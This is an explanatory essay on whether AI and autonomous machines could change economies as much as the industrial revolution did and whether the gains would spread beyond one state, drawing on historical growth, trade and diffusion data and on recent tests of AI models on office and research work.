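# Could AI Bring Change on the Scale of the Industrial Revolution, and Would It Reach Beyond One State?

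## What the industrial revolution changed and how it spread from Britain

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming or planning. An autonomous machine is a vehicle, robot or drone that carries out a task without a person steering each step. People who study the economics of AI disagree about how much such machines will change the world economy and who will gain. One argument, which has four steps, holds that the change will rival the industrial revolution and that most of the world will share in it. The industrial revolution began in Britain in the late 18th century and brought a lasting change in growth and living conditions.

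1. AI and autonomous machines will match or beat people at many activities.
2. Machines that can do this will change economies as much as the industrial revolution did.
3. Companies sell these machines commercially, and what companies sell commercially crosses borders.
4. So the change will be broad: most countries will use the technology and gain income from it.

Steps 1 and 2 concern the scale of change. If both hold, AI is "transformative", the usual term for AI that brings about change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Who gets the income is a separate question. The argument has a gap between step 3, which concerns machines crossing borders, and step 4, which concerns income, because a country can import many machines and stay poor. Change is confined, as opposed to broad, when income and power stay mostly with one state, wherever people use the technology.

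The industrial revolution is the standard of comparison in step 2. It is also a well-documented case of technology spreading beyond the country that invented it, so it is relevant to both halves of the argument.

Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value added from producing goods and services in a country in a year. GDP per capita is that total divided by the population. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in each.

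An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers using large amounts of data. Running the model means using the trained numbers to do a task, such as answering a question or steering a truck. Both require compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough compute can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and rent out access.

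### Growth before and after

English incomes grew before the industrial revolution, but very slowly. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the national accounts from estimates of population, land use and the output of farms, industry and services. They found that GDP per head doubled between 1270 and 1700, which counts against the older picture of a stagnant economy in which population growth cancelled out every improvement. But doubling over 430 years means growth of only about 0.16 percent a year, or roughly a tenth over a sixty-year life.

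GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced a new version of a widely used database of historical incomes, estimated that world GDP per head rose 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020. The average income in 2020 was therefore almost 14 times that in 1820. This implies growth of about 1.3 percent a year, which doubles incomes roughly every 53 years. Some places had grown before then, but GGDC found that the world economy as a whole accelerated only after 1820.

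For Britain in the years between, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, split growth into its parts with a standard formula:

growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + growth of total factor productivity

Capital here means equipment and buildings. The weight α is the share of profits in national income, which Crafts set at 0.40 up to 1830 and 0.35 from then until 1913. Total factor productivity growth is the part of growth in output per hour that extra capital does not explain, and economists usually attribute it to better technology and organisation. From 1856 to 1873, capital per hour grew by 2.06 percent a year, which contributed 0.72 percentage points (0.35 × 2.06) to growth in output per hour. Output per hour happened to grow at the same 2.06 percent, so the other 1.34 points came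 from total factor productivity.

British growth, percent a year, from Crafts:

| Period | GDP | Output per hour | Part due to more capital per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
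| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

Productivity grew surprisingly little in the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Between 1800 and 1830 GDP grew by 1.62 percent a year, but hours worked grew by 1.33 percent, so most of the extra output came from extra work. Productivity growth reached its 19th-century peak only after 1856, nearly a century after the first cotton-spinning machines. Economists used to think productivity had grown faster in the early decades. In 1981 Charles Feinstein put total factor productivity growth for 1801 to 1830 at 1.3 percent a year, about seven times the newer figure, because he relied on output estimates that later research lowered. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviewed the more recent work and again found a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off.

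Steam is the clearest case of the delay. It was the general-purpose technology of its day, yet Crafts estimates that between 1760 and 1830 it added almost nothing to annual productivity growth, only 0.003 percentage points for labour productivity and 0.014 for total factor productivity. Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that this was because the industries that took up steam early were a small fraction of the economy.

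So an observer in 1800 with perfect statistics would have seen only a modest improvement. Weak early productivity figures for AI are therefore poor evidence against step 2, but they don't support it either, since many technologies start with weak figures and never become important. Kishtainy thinks AI could act faster than steam did, because computers and communications technology raised productivity sooner and by more than early steam power did.

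Living conditions lagged as well. Output per worker rose in the early industrial revolution while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. Real wages rose in line with productivity only after the mid-19th century, according to work by the economic historian Robert Allen that Kishtainy cites. Mechanised weaving devastated Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay. Crafts takes a milder view, arguing that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome given the surging population.

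### Where the manufacturing went

The growth figures show the scale of the change. The clearest evidence of its breadth is in the shares of world manufacturing that Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives for 1750 to 1900.

Share of world manufacturing output, percent:

| Year | United Kingdom | Germany | United States | Japan | China | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
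| 1750 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

In 1750 China and South Asia together made 57 percent of the world's manufactured goods. By 1900 they made 8 percent. Britain's share rose twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, but even in 1880 the country known as the workshop of the world made less than a quarter of the total. Its share then slipped as the United States and Germany grew.

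As China's and India's shares of world manufacturing shrank, their output per person also fell, rather than just growing more slowly than other countries'. The economic historian Paul Bairoch built an index of manufacturing per head, reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. In 1750 Britain stood at 10, China at 8 and India at 7, differences small enough that countries with large populations also had large shares. By 1913 Britain had reached 115, while China had fallen to 3 and India to 2. According to the textbook, the data are far from perfect. With values this low, rounding alone could shift the Indian figure a good deal, but it could hardly turn the fall into a rise.

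Some other countries did catch up. On the same index, the United States rose from 4 in 1750 to 126 in 1913, ahead of Britain. Belgium reached 88, Germany 85 and France 59, while Russia reached only 20. A century and a half after the first machines, the industrial revolution had spread beyond Britain and transformed perhaps half a dozen other countries, but most of humanity lived elsewhere. This outcome falls between confined change and broad change, and the argument about AI has to allow for a similar one.

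### Why the machines first paid in Britain

Robert Allen argues that Britain had a head start because the machines were worth using only there. He made the case in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* and summarised it for VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research.

The account begins with trade with Europe, and later with the Americas and India, which increased London's population from 50,000 in 1500 to half a million in 1700. The growing city ran short of firewood, and by the end of the 16th century wood cost twice as much as coal for the same heat. Builders therefore put up houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys suited to burning coal, and it became profitable to mine coal in Northumberland and ship it down the coast. Britain had the cheapest energy in the world on its coalfields.

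The same boom pushed up wages. Most labourers in 18th-century Europe and Asia earned just enough to subsist, mainly on the cheapest local grain. Labourers in London and Amsterdam earned about four times that and spent the difference on beef, beer, sugar and tea.

Both prices enter into whether a labour-saving machine is worth buying. It pays when

wage × hours of work saved > yearly cost of the machine + price of fuel × fuel burned

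High wages increase the money a machine saves on labour, and cheap coal reduces the cost of running it, so the same machine could earn a profit in Lancashire and lose money in Normandy. Allen finds the same pattern in pottery. English kilns were cheap to build but let much of their heat escape through a hole in the top, whereas Chinese kilns cost more and drew the heat through a series of chambers because fuel was expensive in China.

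The spinning jenny is the best test, because France obtained one almost at once. James Hargreaves perfected the jenny, the first machine to spin cotton successfully, in the late 1760s. In 1771 John Holker, an English exile who inspected foreign manufactures for the French government, smuggled one into France. The French made demonstration models and installed jennies in large state-supported workshops. Yet by the late 1780s France had only 900 jennies, while England had over 20,000. In *The Industrial Revolution in miniature*, Allen calculated what a jenny would have earned in Britain, France and India, and found that it was profitable only in Britain. By the same reasoning, Britain was the only country where it made sense to spend money inventing one.

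Early 18th-century steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. By the middle of the 19th century, engineers had cut that to 2 pounds. If coal cost ten times as much in a foreign town as in Newcastle, a mill owner there with a mid-19th-century engine would still have paid less than half as much for each unit of power as a Newcastle owner had paid with an early one. British engineers had been trying to save money at home, but their improvements also made the machines profitable in France, where energy was expensive, and in India, where labour was cheap. Allen dates the worldwide spread of the industrial revolution from that point.

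The main objection is that British wages may not have been high in the places and trades that industrialised. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared growth across English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that started with low wages and a good supply of mechanical skill. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. They also dispute the view that living standards stagnated during the period. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of what hand spinners earned before mechanisation and found that their pay was low. Allen replied that this evidence relied on part-time and low-quality workers. Humphries and Schneider enlarged the dataset in *Losing the thread* and reported the same result.

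A comparison of English counties cannot settle a question about countries, because a county with low wages by English standards might still have had high wages by French ones. The spinners' pay is a bigger problem for Allen's theory, since spinning is its leading example and the calculation of the jenny's profitability depends on what an hour of hand spinning cost. But a theory based on skill alone does not easily explain the failure of an ironworks that the French government sponsored in Burgundy in the 1780s. The ironworks had adequate raw materials, plenty of capital and outstanding English engineers, but it failed because French coal was too expensive. Prices and skills probably both mattered, and under either theory a working machine was not enough. A country also needed a reason to use it and people who could keep it running.

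### The bans on emigration and machinery

For well over a century, British governments tried to keep both the machines and the people who understood them at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces this effort through the records of the Board of Trade, the government office that did much to coordinate it. Parliament passed the first of the textile acts in 1695 and added to them repeatedly up to 1786. Other acts covered the metal trades, and one in 1786 extended the export ban to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament made the law on enticing coal miners to emigrate the same as the law on enticing manufacturing workers.

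A notice in The Gazette, the government's official journal, warned that a ship's captain who knowingly let prohibited tools aboard would forfeit £100. The customs officer who seized such tools kept half of what they fetched at auction.

Parliament began by repealing the laws against skilled workers emigrating, in 1824. In May of that year, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a House of Commons committee called the laws unjust and unwise and recommended their complete repeal. The committee also found that the laws were keeping British artisans abroad, because they believed they would be punished if they came home.

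The ban on exporting machinery lasted another nineteen years. In February 1825 Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament, told the Commons that customs officers had testified they could hardly tell prohibited machines from permitted ones (Hansard). A committee proposed that the government meanwhile license exports case by case, and the Board of Trade went on to do so. Full repeal came in August 1843, when William Gladstone, the board's president, brought in a bill to end the ban.

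Gladstone's speech, recorded in Hansard, describes how machines had been smuggled out of Britain. Smugglers took them apart and shipped the pieces separately, often by way of the coastal trade. If officers seized some of the pieces, the original owner bought them back for a nominal sum, because nobody else wanted them, and then exported them. Exporters also used licences as cover. They shipped large licensed orders in instalments, and officials who saw only loose parts could not easily check them against the licence. The Earl of Dalhousie, moving the same measure in the House of Lords, recalled a witness who had boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle by such methods. In the same debate, also recorded in Hansard, Dalhousie pointed out that tools, models, steam engines and artisans could already leave legally.

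Gladstone also estimated how much the ban raised foreign manufacturers' costs. While they still depended on smuggling, they paid 50 percent more for machinery than British manufacturers did. Once they had their own machine-makers, the gap fell to 20 or 30 percent. Transport and import duties would account for most of that gap even under free trade, leaving 5 to 10 percent attributable to the ban. Machinery made up at most 5 percent of the cost of the finished goods, so the ban added between a quarter and a half of one percent to the cost of a foreign rival's cloth.

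Britain's ban on machinery exports was only a small handicap to foreign industry, and it sent business to a new competitor, Belgium. Belgian machine-makers exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, a boom year. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had ordered from Belgium but would have ordered from England if the law had allowed it. When Britain relaxed the ban on cotton machinery, firms in Zurich stopped making it because they could not compete with Lancashire.

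Gladstone was arguing for a bill, and many of the figures came from machine-makers who wanted the business. The Earl of Stanhope, almost alone in opposing repeal in the Lords, pointed out that if machinery already left the country freely, repeal could not increase exports much. Yet its supporters promised a large increase, and one group of machine-makers had told Gladstone that orders would be ten times higher without the ban. Stanhope thought the law could still work if officials required machine-makers to report who their customers were.

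Both sides were partly right. The ban restricted sales of British machines but did much less to limit the use of machines abroad, because a determined buyer could smuggle one, hire an English mechanic or order from Belgium. Jeremy reached a similar conclusion from the Board of Trade's own papers. He found that the policy grew steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Gladstone granted that the monopoly had seemed to hold in earlier times. But if Allen is right, the law had little to do with even that, since the French had the jenny within a few years and found little use for it.

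### How long technologies take to arrive

New machines have usually taken decades to spread from one country to another. Economists measure this delay by the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from the last two centuries, and found an average of 45 years.

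Countries and technologies differ widely around this average, and newer technologies have arrived faster than older ones. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by the same economists (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito), found a similar trend in how much of a technology each country uses, rather than when it first appears. The gaps between countries closed at an average of 4 percent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. They closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

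This supports step 3 of the argument about AI, since technologies do cross borders and have been doing so faster. The support for step 4 is much weaker. Comin and colleagues also found that the same countries tend to lead, and the same ones to trail, across technologies, and that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as in income per head. First use is also a low bar, since a single railway line is enough for a country to count as having railways. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology but falling further behind in how widely they then use it.

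## What counts as change on that scale, and what counts as broad

Scale is how much a technology changes growth and living conditions, and breadth is how many countries share in the result. The two need separate definitions because a technology can reach nearly every country while income gaps between them widen.

### Definitions of transformative AI

The standard definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

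- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in the world of 2016.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

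AI could qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at everything. For example, it could be superhuman in a few sciences and useless elsewhere.

The condition about jobs and wages concerns what machines can do, while the short definition concerns their effect on the world. Karnofsky thought AI meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the short one, but neither strictly implies the other. Some later definitions require much more capable machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) both define transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and both treat this as equivalent to Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution. Defining the term by ability assumes step 2 of the argument, that machines able to match people will change economies as much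 as the industrial revolution did. The term has to refer to the change itself if that step is to remain an open question.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought writers used "transformative" too loosely and proposed three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

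- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A rise in productivity across the economy is one sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI also shifts the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

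Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky meant. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also use "broad" for change across many areas of life, not across many countries, so a technology that remade every home and factory in a single country would count as broad. They point out that clusters of technologies have reached the radical level, but probably no single technology has done so alone, not even steam. AI could itself be a cluster, since the same methods produce translation, image recognition and robot control.

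Forecasts of "transformative" AI depend heavily on which level of impact the word refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance to the level of electricity, 24 percent to the level of agriculture and 11 percent to the top level, the rise of humans. They therefore gave "transformative" AI by 2040 a 70 percent chance if the word means the level of electricity or higher, and a 35 percent chance if it means the level of agriculture or higher.

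Other definitions are looser still. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found uses of the term ranging from the reorganisation of an industry to a new industrial revolution. It also mentions Microsoft's threshold of $100 billion in profit, which a company could earn without any lasting change in how most people live.

### How large the industrial revolution was

Luke Muehlhauser, also of Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the comparison in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which charts six measures of human welfare and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

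All six lines are nearly flat for most of that time, then bend sharply soon after 1800. Before the industrial revolution, average world life expectancy probably varied by only about 5 years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000.

No other event in recorded history changed these lines by a comparable amount. By Muehlhauser's estimate, the Black Death killed 9.7 percent of the world's population, yet life expectancy soon recovered. The Second World War, the deadliest event ever in absolute numbers, appears as a small kink in the curve of world population. Even a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy. In a shorter note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser warned against confusing change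 of this size with the "fourth industrial revolution," a business term that usually refers to something much smaller.

The comparison has weaknesses, several of which Muehlhauser points out. Nobody has long-run data on happiness or social ties. The estimates of energy use and war-making capacity cover only the most developed regions of the West and East, so the world as a whole probably changed less. The income figures are also shaky. They imply a rise of more than thirtyfold since 1800, whereas GGDC's estimates give almost fourteenfold since 1820. Muehlhauser also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the bends, but said this is quite plausibly wrong.

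The charts also make everything that followed the first event look like its result. Electricity arrived when the lines were already climbing steeply, so it caused no visible bend, but the climb might have stopped without it. Comparing AI with the industrial revolution therefore means comparing one technology with two centuries of inventions, and a fair test has to allow AI some decades too.

### Tests of scale, and where they disagree

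The growth rate is the most common test. People often find growth rates hard to picture, and doubling times are easier. If output grows by a fraction g each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 3 percent, g is 0.03 and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or about 23 years.

| Growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Output after 30 years (start = 1) |
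|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32% | World income per head, 1820–2020 | 53 years | 1.5 |
| 1.8% | Income per head in 2100 without AI, in a climate-economy model | 39 years | 1.7 |
| 3% | Roughly the recent growth of total world output | 23 years | 2.4 |
| 4.1% | "Industrial-revolution-like" AI in the same model | 17 years | 3.3 |
| 20% | Lower end of the range in *The Economics of p(doom)* | 3.8 years | 237 |
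| 30% | Upper end of that range | 2.6 years | 2,620 |

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to a standard model of the climate and the economy. They took per-head growth of 4.1 percent in 2100 as consistent with past industrial revolutions. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that growth could go much higher once human labour no longer limits output, rising towards the rate at which compute accumulates, which the paper puts at 20 to 30 percent a year.

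Both works refer to the industrial revolution, but their figures differ by a factor of five to seven. Part of the difficulty is that "comparable" can mean adding the same amount to growth or multiplying it by the same factor. English income per head grew by about 0.16 percent a year before 1700, and world income per head by 1.3 percent a year after 1820. If England is a rough stand-in for the earlier world, growth rose by about 1.1 percentage points, or about eightfold. From a starting rate of 1.8 percent, the same addition would give growth of about 3 percent a year, and the same multiplication about 15 percent. AI could therefore match the industrial revolution by either measure while growth stayed well below 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth.

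According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. The industrial revolution might fail this test, depending on which years the average covers. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) found no productivity growth in England before 1600. They estimated that productivity then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Growth in the later period was therefore two and a half times the 1600–1800 average. If the average goes back to 1250, it falls to about 0.7 percent a decade, and the increase is sevenfold.

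For a lasting change in living conditions, the level of output after several decades matters more than growth in the fastest year, and the two measures can rank economies differently. Suppose one economy grows by 30 percent a year for three years and then by 3 percent a year for the next 27. It ends up 4.9 times as large as it began. An economy that grows by a steady 6 percent a year never looks explosive, but after 30 years it is 5.7 times as large.

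In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report that the economists Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out much of what AI would change, such as free digital services and improvements in quality. That is a reason to look at people's lives directly.

Life expectancy is one test of such change, but it responds slowly. Davenport and Oeppen (2024), in *Three score and ten?*, put English life expectancy at birth between 35 and 40 years for the two centuries before 1800. A gain of about 12 years came only between the mid-19th century and 1914, according to *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910*. Anyone who relied on this test would have missed most of the industrial revolution as it happened. Health can also improve for reasons that have little to do with factory machinery, such as clean water.

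Measuring the Industrial Revolution by people's occupations dates it too early. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, counted the men who made physical products for a living, from blacksmiths and home weavers to builders and factory hands. They were just under 17 percent of working men in 1381, 30 percent in 1601 and 43 percent in 1701. The share then stayed almost flat until after 1900, so the shift out of farming was over before the first cotton-spinning machines. The change after 1750 was in how much each worker produced. Before then, raising industrial output had required a larger share of men, most of them working by hand at low productivity.

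This matters for AI because changes in employment are among the first things people look for. English experience suggests that jobs can shift enormously without a take-off in productivity, and that a take-off need not move many workers between broad categories of work. Shaw-Taylor's figures cover only men. They also group village carpenters with mill hands, so a finer classification would show more change after 1750.

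Energy use turned upward soon after 1800 on Muehlhauser's chart, at about the same time as income. Energy use is a less reliable guide for AI, since data centres consume energy whether or not their output is worth much. Ye and colleagues also modelled a modest future in which AI matters about as much as earlier information technology. In that future, growth per head around 2100 is only 0.3 percentage points higher than without AI, but annual greenhouse gas emissions are 23 percent higher. Emissions are only a rough proxy for energy use, and the figures assume weak climate policy, but they show how energy use could rise a lot while income rises only a little.

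Because the standard covers both growth and living conditions, showing change on that scale requires meeting at least two of these tests: growth must stay faster for decades, and ordinary people must clearly be able to buy more or live longer. Shifts in jobs and energy use are useful early signs, but neither is enough.

### Four questions about breadth

The world as a whole can pass all these tests while most countries gain little. Suppose a state with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent a year for ten years while the rest of the world grew by 2 percent a year. World output would more than quadruple, and that state would produce 79 percent of it.

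Economists who expect very large change do not assume it will be broad. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned in a signed statement that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did. Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers, said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), that it was "not predetermined" whether AI would raise living standards broadly or severely concentrate wealth.

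Breadth comes down to four questions, and each calls for its own evidence.

- **Who can use the technology?** Sales, downloads and surveys of users help to answer this.
- **Who can make it?** The evidence is a list of countries that can produce the technology and its essential parts without another state's permission.
- **Who earns from it?** The best measure is gross national income, which counts what a country's residents receive. Unlike GDP, it leaves out profits that go to foreign owners. If a foreign company builds a data centre and takes the profits home, the host's GDP rises by more than its national income.
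- **Whose power does it raise?** Power here means the ability to coerce other states or to resist coercion, with weapons or by cutting off supplies.

The table applies these questions to five technologies. The scale ratings for electricity and nuclear weapons follow Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. The other ratings are rough judgements.

| Technology | Scale | Who can use it | Who can make it | Who earns from it | Whose power it raises |
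|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton machinery, around 1830 | Small so far, but part of a change that became very large | Mills in Britain, parts of Europe and the United States | Mainly Britain, with Belgium and a few others catching up | Mainly British owners; buyers of cheap cloth everywhere save money | Britain |
| Electricity | Very large, but below the industrial revolution | Nearly every country, though not every household | Nearly every country can generate it; fewer build the heavy equipment | Most countries, very unequally | Industrial countries in general |
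| Nuclear weapons | Extreme in warfare, small elsewhere | Nine states | The same nine | Almost nobody | The nine, and to some extent their allies |
| Satellite navigation | Moderate | Anyone with a receiver | Receivers: many countries. Global satellite systems: the United States, Russia, China and the European Union | Users everywhere; makers of chips and software in a few countries | The owners of the satellites, most of all the United States |
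| Mobile phones | Large, but below electricity | Most adults in nearly every country | Many countries assemble them; few design the main chips and software | Users and local networks everywhere; handset profits go mostly to a few firms | Mainly states that host the key suppliers |

Wide use of a technology doesn't mean that power over it is widely shared. Taxi drivers in Nairobi and New York receive the same free signal from GPS, the American satellite navigation system. But the US government controls the satellites, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. Russia, China and the European Union could have kept using GPS, but they chose to pay for their own systems.

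Nuclear weapons raise a country's power without producing income. Countries that assemble mobile phones do not earn most of the profit, because the chips and software come from elsewhere. Of the three technologies, cotton machinery was the worst for the countries left behind. Indians benefited from the machines by being able to buy cheap British cloth, but India's own manufacturing output per head fell.

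Health has spread more widely than income. World life expectancy rose from perhaps 30 years in 1800 to 72.6 in 2019 (Davenport 2021, *Patterns of Death, 1800–2020*). Muehlhauser quotes a finding that no country now has a lower life expectancy than the leading countries had in 1800. A poor country can therefore gain a great deal from the industrial age without catching up in income, and measuring breadth by income alone would miss that gain. But longer lives in poor countries do not prove that income or power has spread.

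### When everyone uses a technology and one state collects the income

The argument about AI is hardest to defend if every country uses the technology but most of the income goes to a single state. Step 3 would be correct, because the technology would have spread to every country, but step 4 would fail.

Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton have modelled how this could happen. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise the work, AI has high fixed costs, and its suppliers benefit from large networks and from their data, so a few of them may come to dominate. Workers in countries that import AI can then lose their jobs and also pay high prices to the suppliers. The importing country can be worse off even though AI has made it more productive.

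This sounds paradoxical, but simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose firms in an importing country pay workers $100 million a year for a certain job. A foreign AI service can do the same job for $95 million, so the firms switch and save $5 million. The displaced workers find other work, in which they produce and earn $80 million, a loss of $20 million. The country as a whole is $15 million a year poorer. In general,

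change in the country's income = what displaced workers earn in new jobs − what firms pay the foreign supplier

If competition between suppliers pushed the price down to $25 million, the same country would be $55 million a year richer. A survey of AI use would show no difference between the two cases, because the machines, the users and the amount of work they do are the same in both.

The example leaves out a lot, including new products and cheaper goods that might attract more customers. It also assumes that firms switch whenever they save money, regardless of what happens to the workers. But the harm occurs at any price that is low enough for firms to switch and higher than what the displaced workers can earn elsewhere.

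A milder version is harder to classify. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world income, with $7 trillion going to one state and $3 trillion shared among all the others. Most countries use the technology and gain from it, as in broad change, but most of the added income goes to one state, as in confined change. It makes sense to call this confined and record the gains elsewhere separately. Those gains matter for living conditions, because a poor country that gains 5 percent is better off. But power depends on income relative to other states, and the one state has gained far more than any other.

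A state's share of the gains also needs to be compared with its previous share of the world economy. If a country that produces a quarter of world output receives a quarter of the gains, its lead in percentage terms does not change.

### One state, two states, a bloc or a few firms

The condition that "most of the income" goes to one state is hard to meet. Even Britain at its peak made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. By 1900 the United States, Britain and Germany together made 55 percent, but they were rivals, and none of them could have cut off the world's supply alone.

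Everyone else can be much better off with two supplying states than with one. When Britain restricted exports of machinery, buyers went to Belgium. In the arithmetic above, a second supplier might bring the price down from $95 million to near $25 million. A second supplier makes a better bargain possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the two states could avoid competing by dividing the world into spheres of influence or by each refusing to sell to the other's allies.

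A bloc is a group of states that coordinate, for example by agreeing not to export certain machines. If the agreement holds, outsiders face something close to a single supplier. But each member has a reason to break it, because it could win the sales the others give up. Income inside the bloc may also be very uneven, so a bloc's lead is weak evidence that all its members are gaining.

Concentration in a few firms is different from concentration in one state. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that, without redistribution, a narrow group such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres will probably capture the gains. Those owners need not all live in the firm's home country, whose residents receive the income only so far as they own shares, work for the firm or benefit from the taxes it pays. A state could therefore host the world's richest AI companies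 while most of its citizens gained little. The number of firms is also a poor guide to the number of states, since three dominant companies might be based in three different countries and a dozen competitors in just one.

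## Whether AI and autonomous machines match people at many activities

The rest of the argument depends on step 1, because who collects the income from machines matters only if they can do work well enough to earn it. "Match" in that step can mean several things, and people who disagree about AI's abilities often use the word differently.

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as drafting a contract or moving a pallet. A job combines many tasks with the work of connecting them, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that the instructions are wrong. Software that drafts all of a law firm's contracts does not replace the lawyer who negotiates them.

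A system can also perform well on average and still be unreliable on tasks with many steps. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will complete ten steps in a row without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). That rate may be high enough for writing a first draft but too low for running a payroll.

Whether a model matches people at a task also depends on which people it is compared with. A new hire, a freelancer and a specialist with twenty years' experience do the same task very differently, so a model can match one without matching the others.

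### Tests on office and research work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which employees do regularly and which include designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch grades models against the same list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

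*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six recent models reached the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether AI matches people on that task depends on which people it is compared with. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

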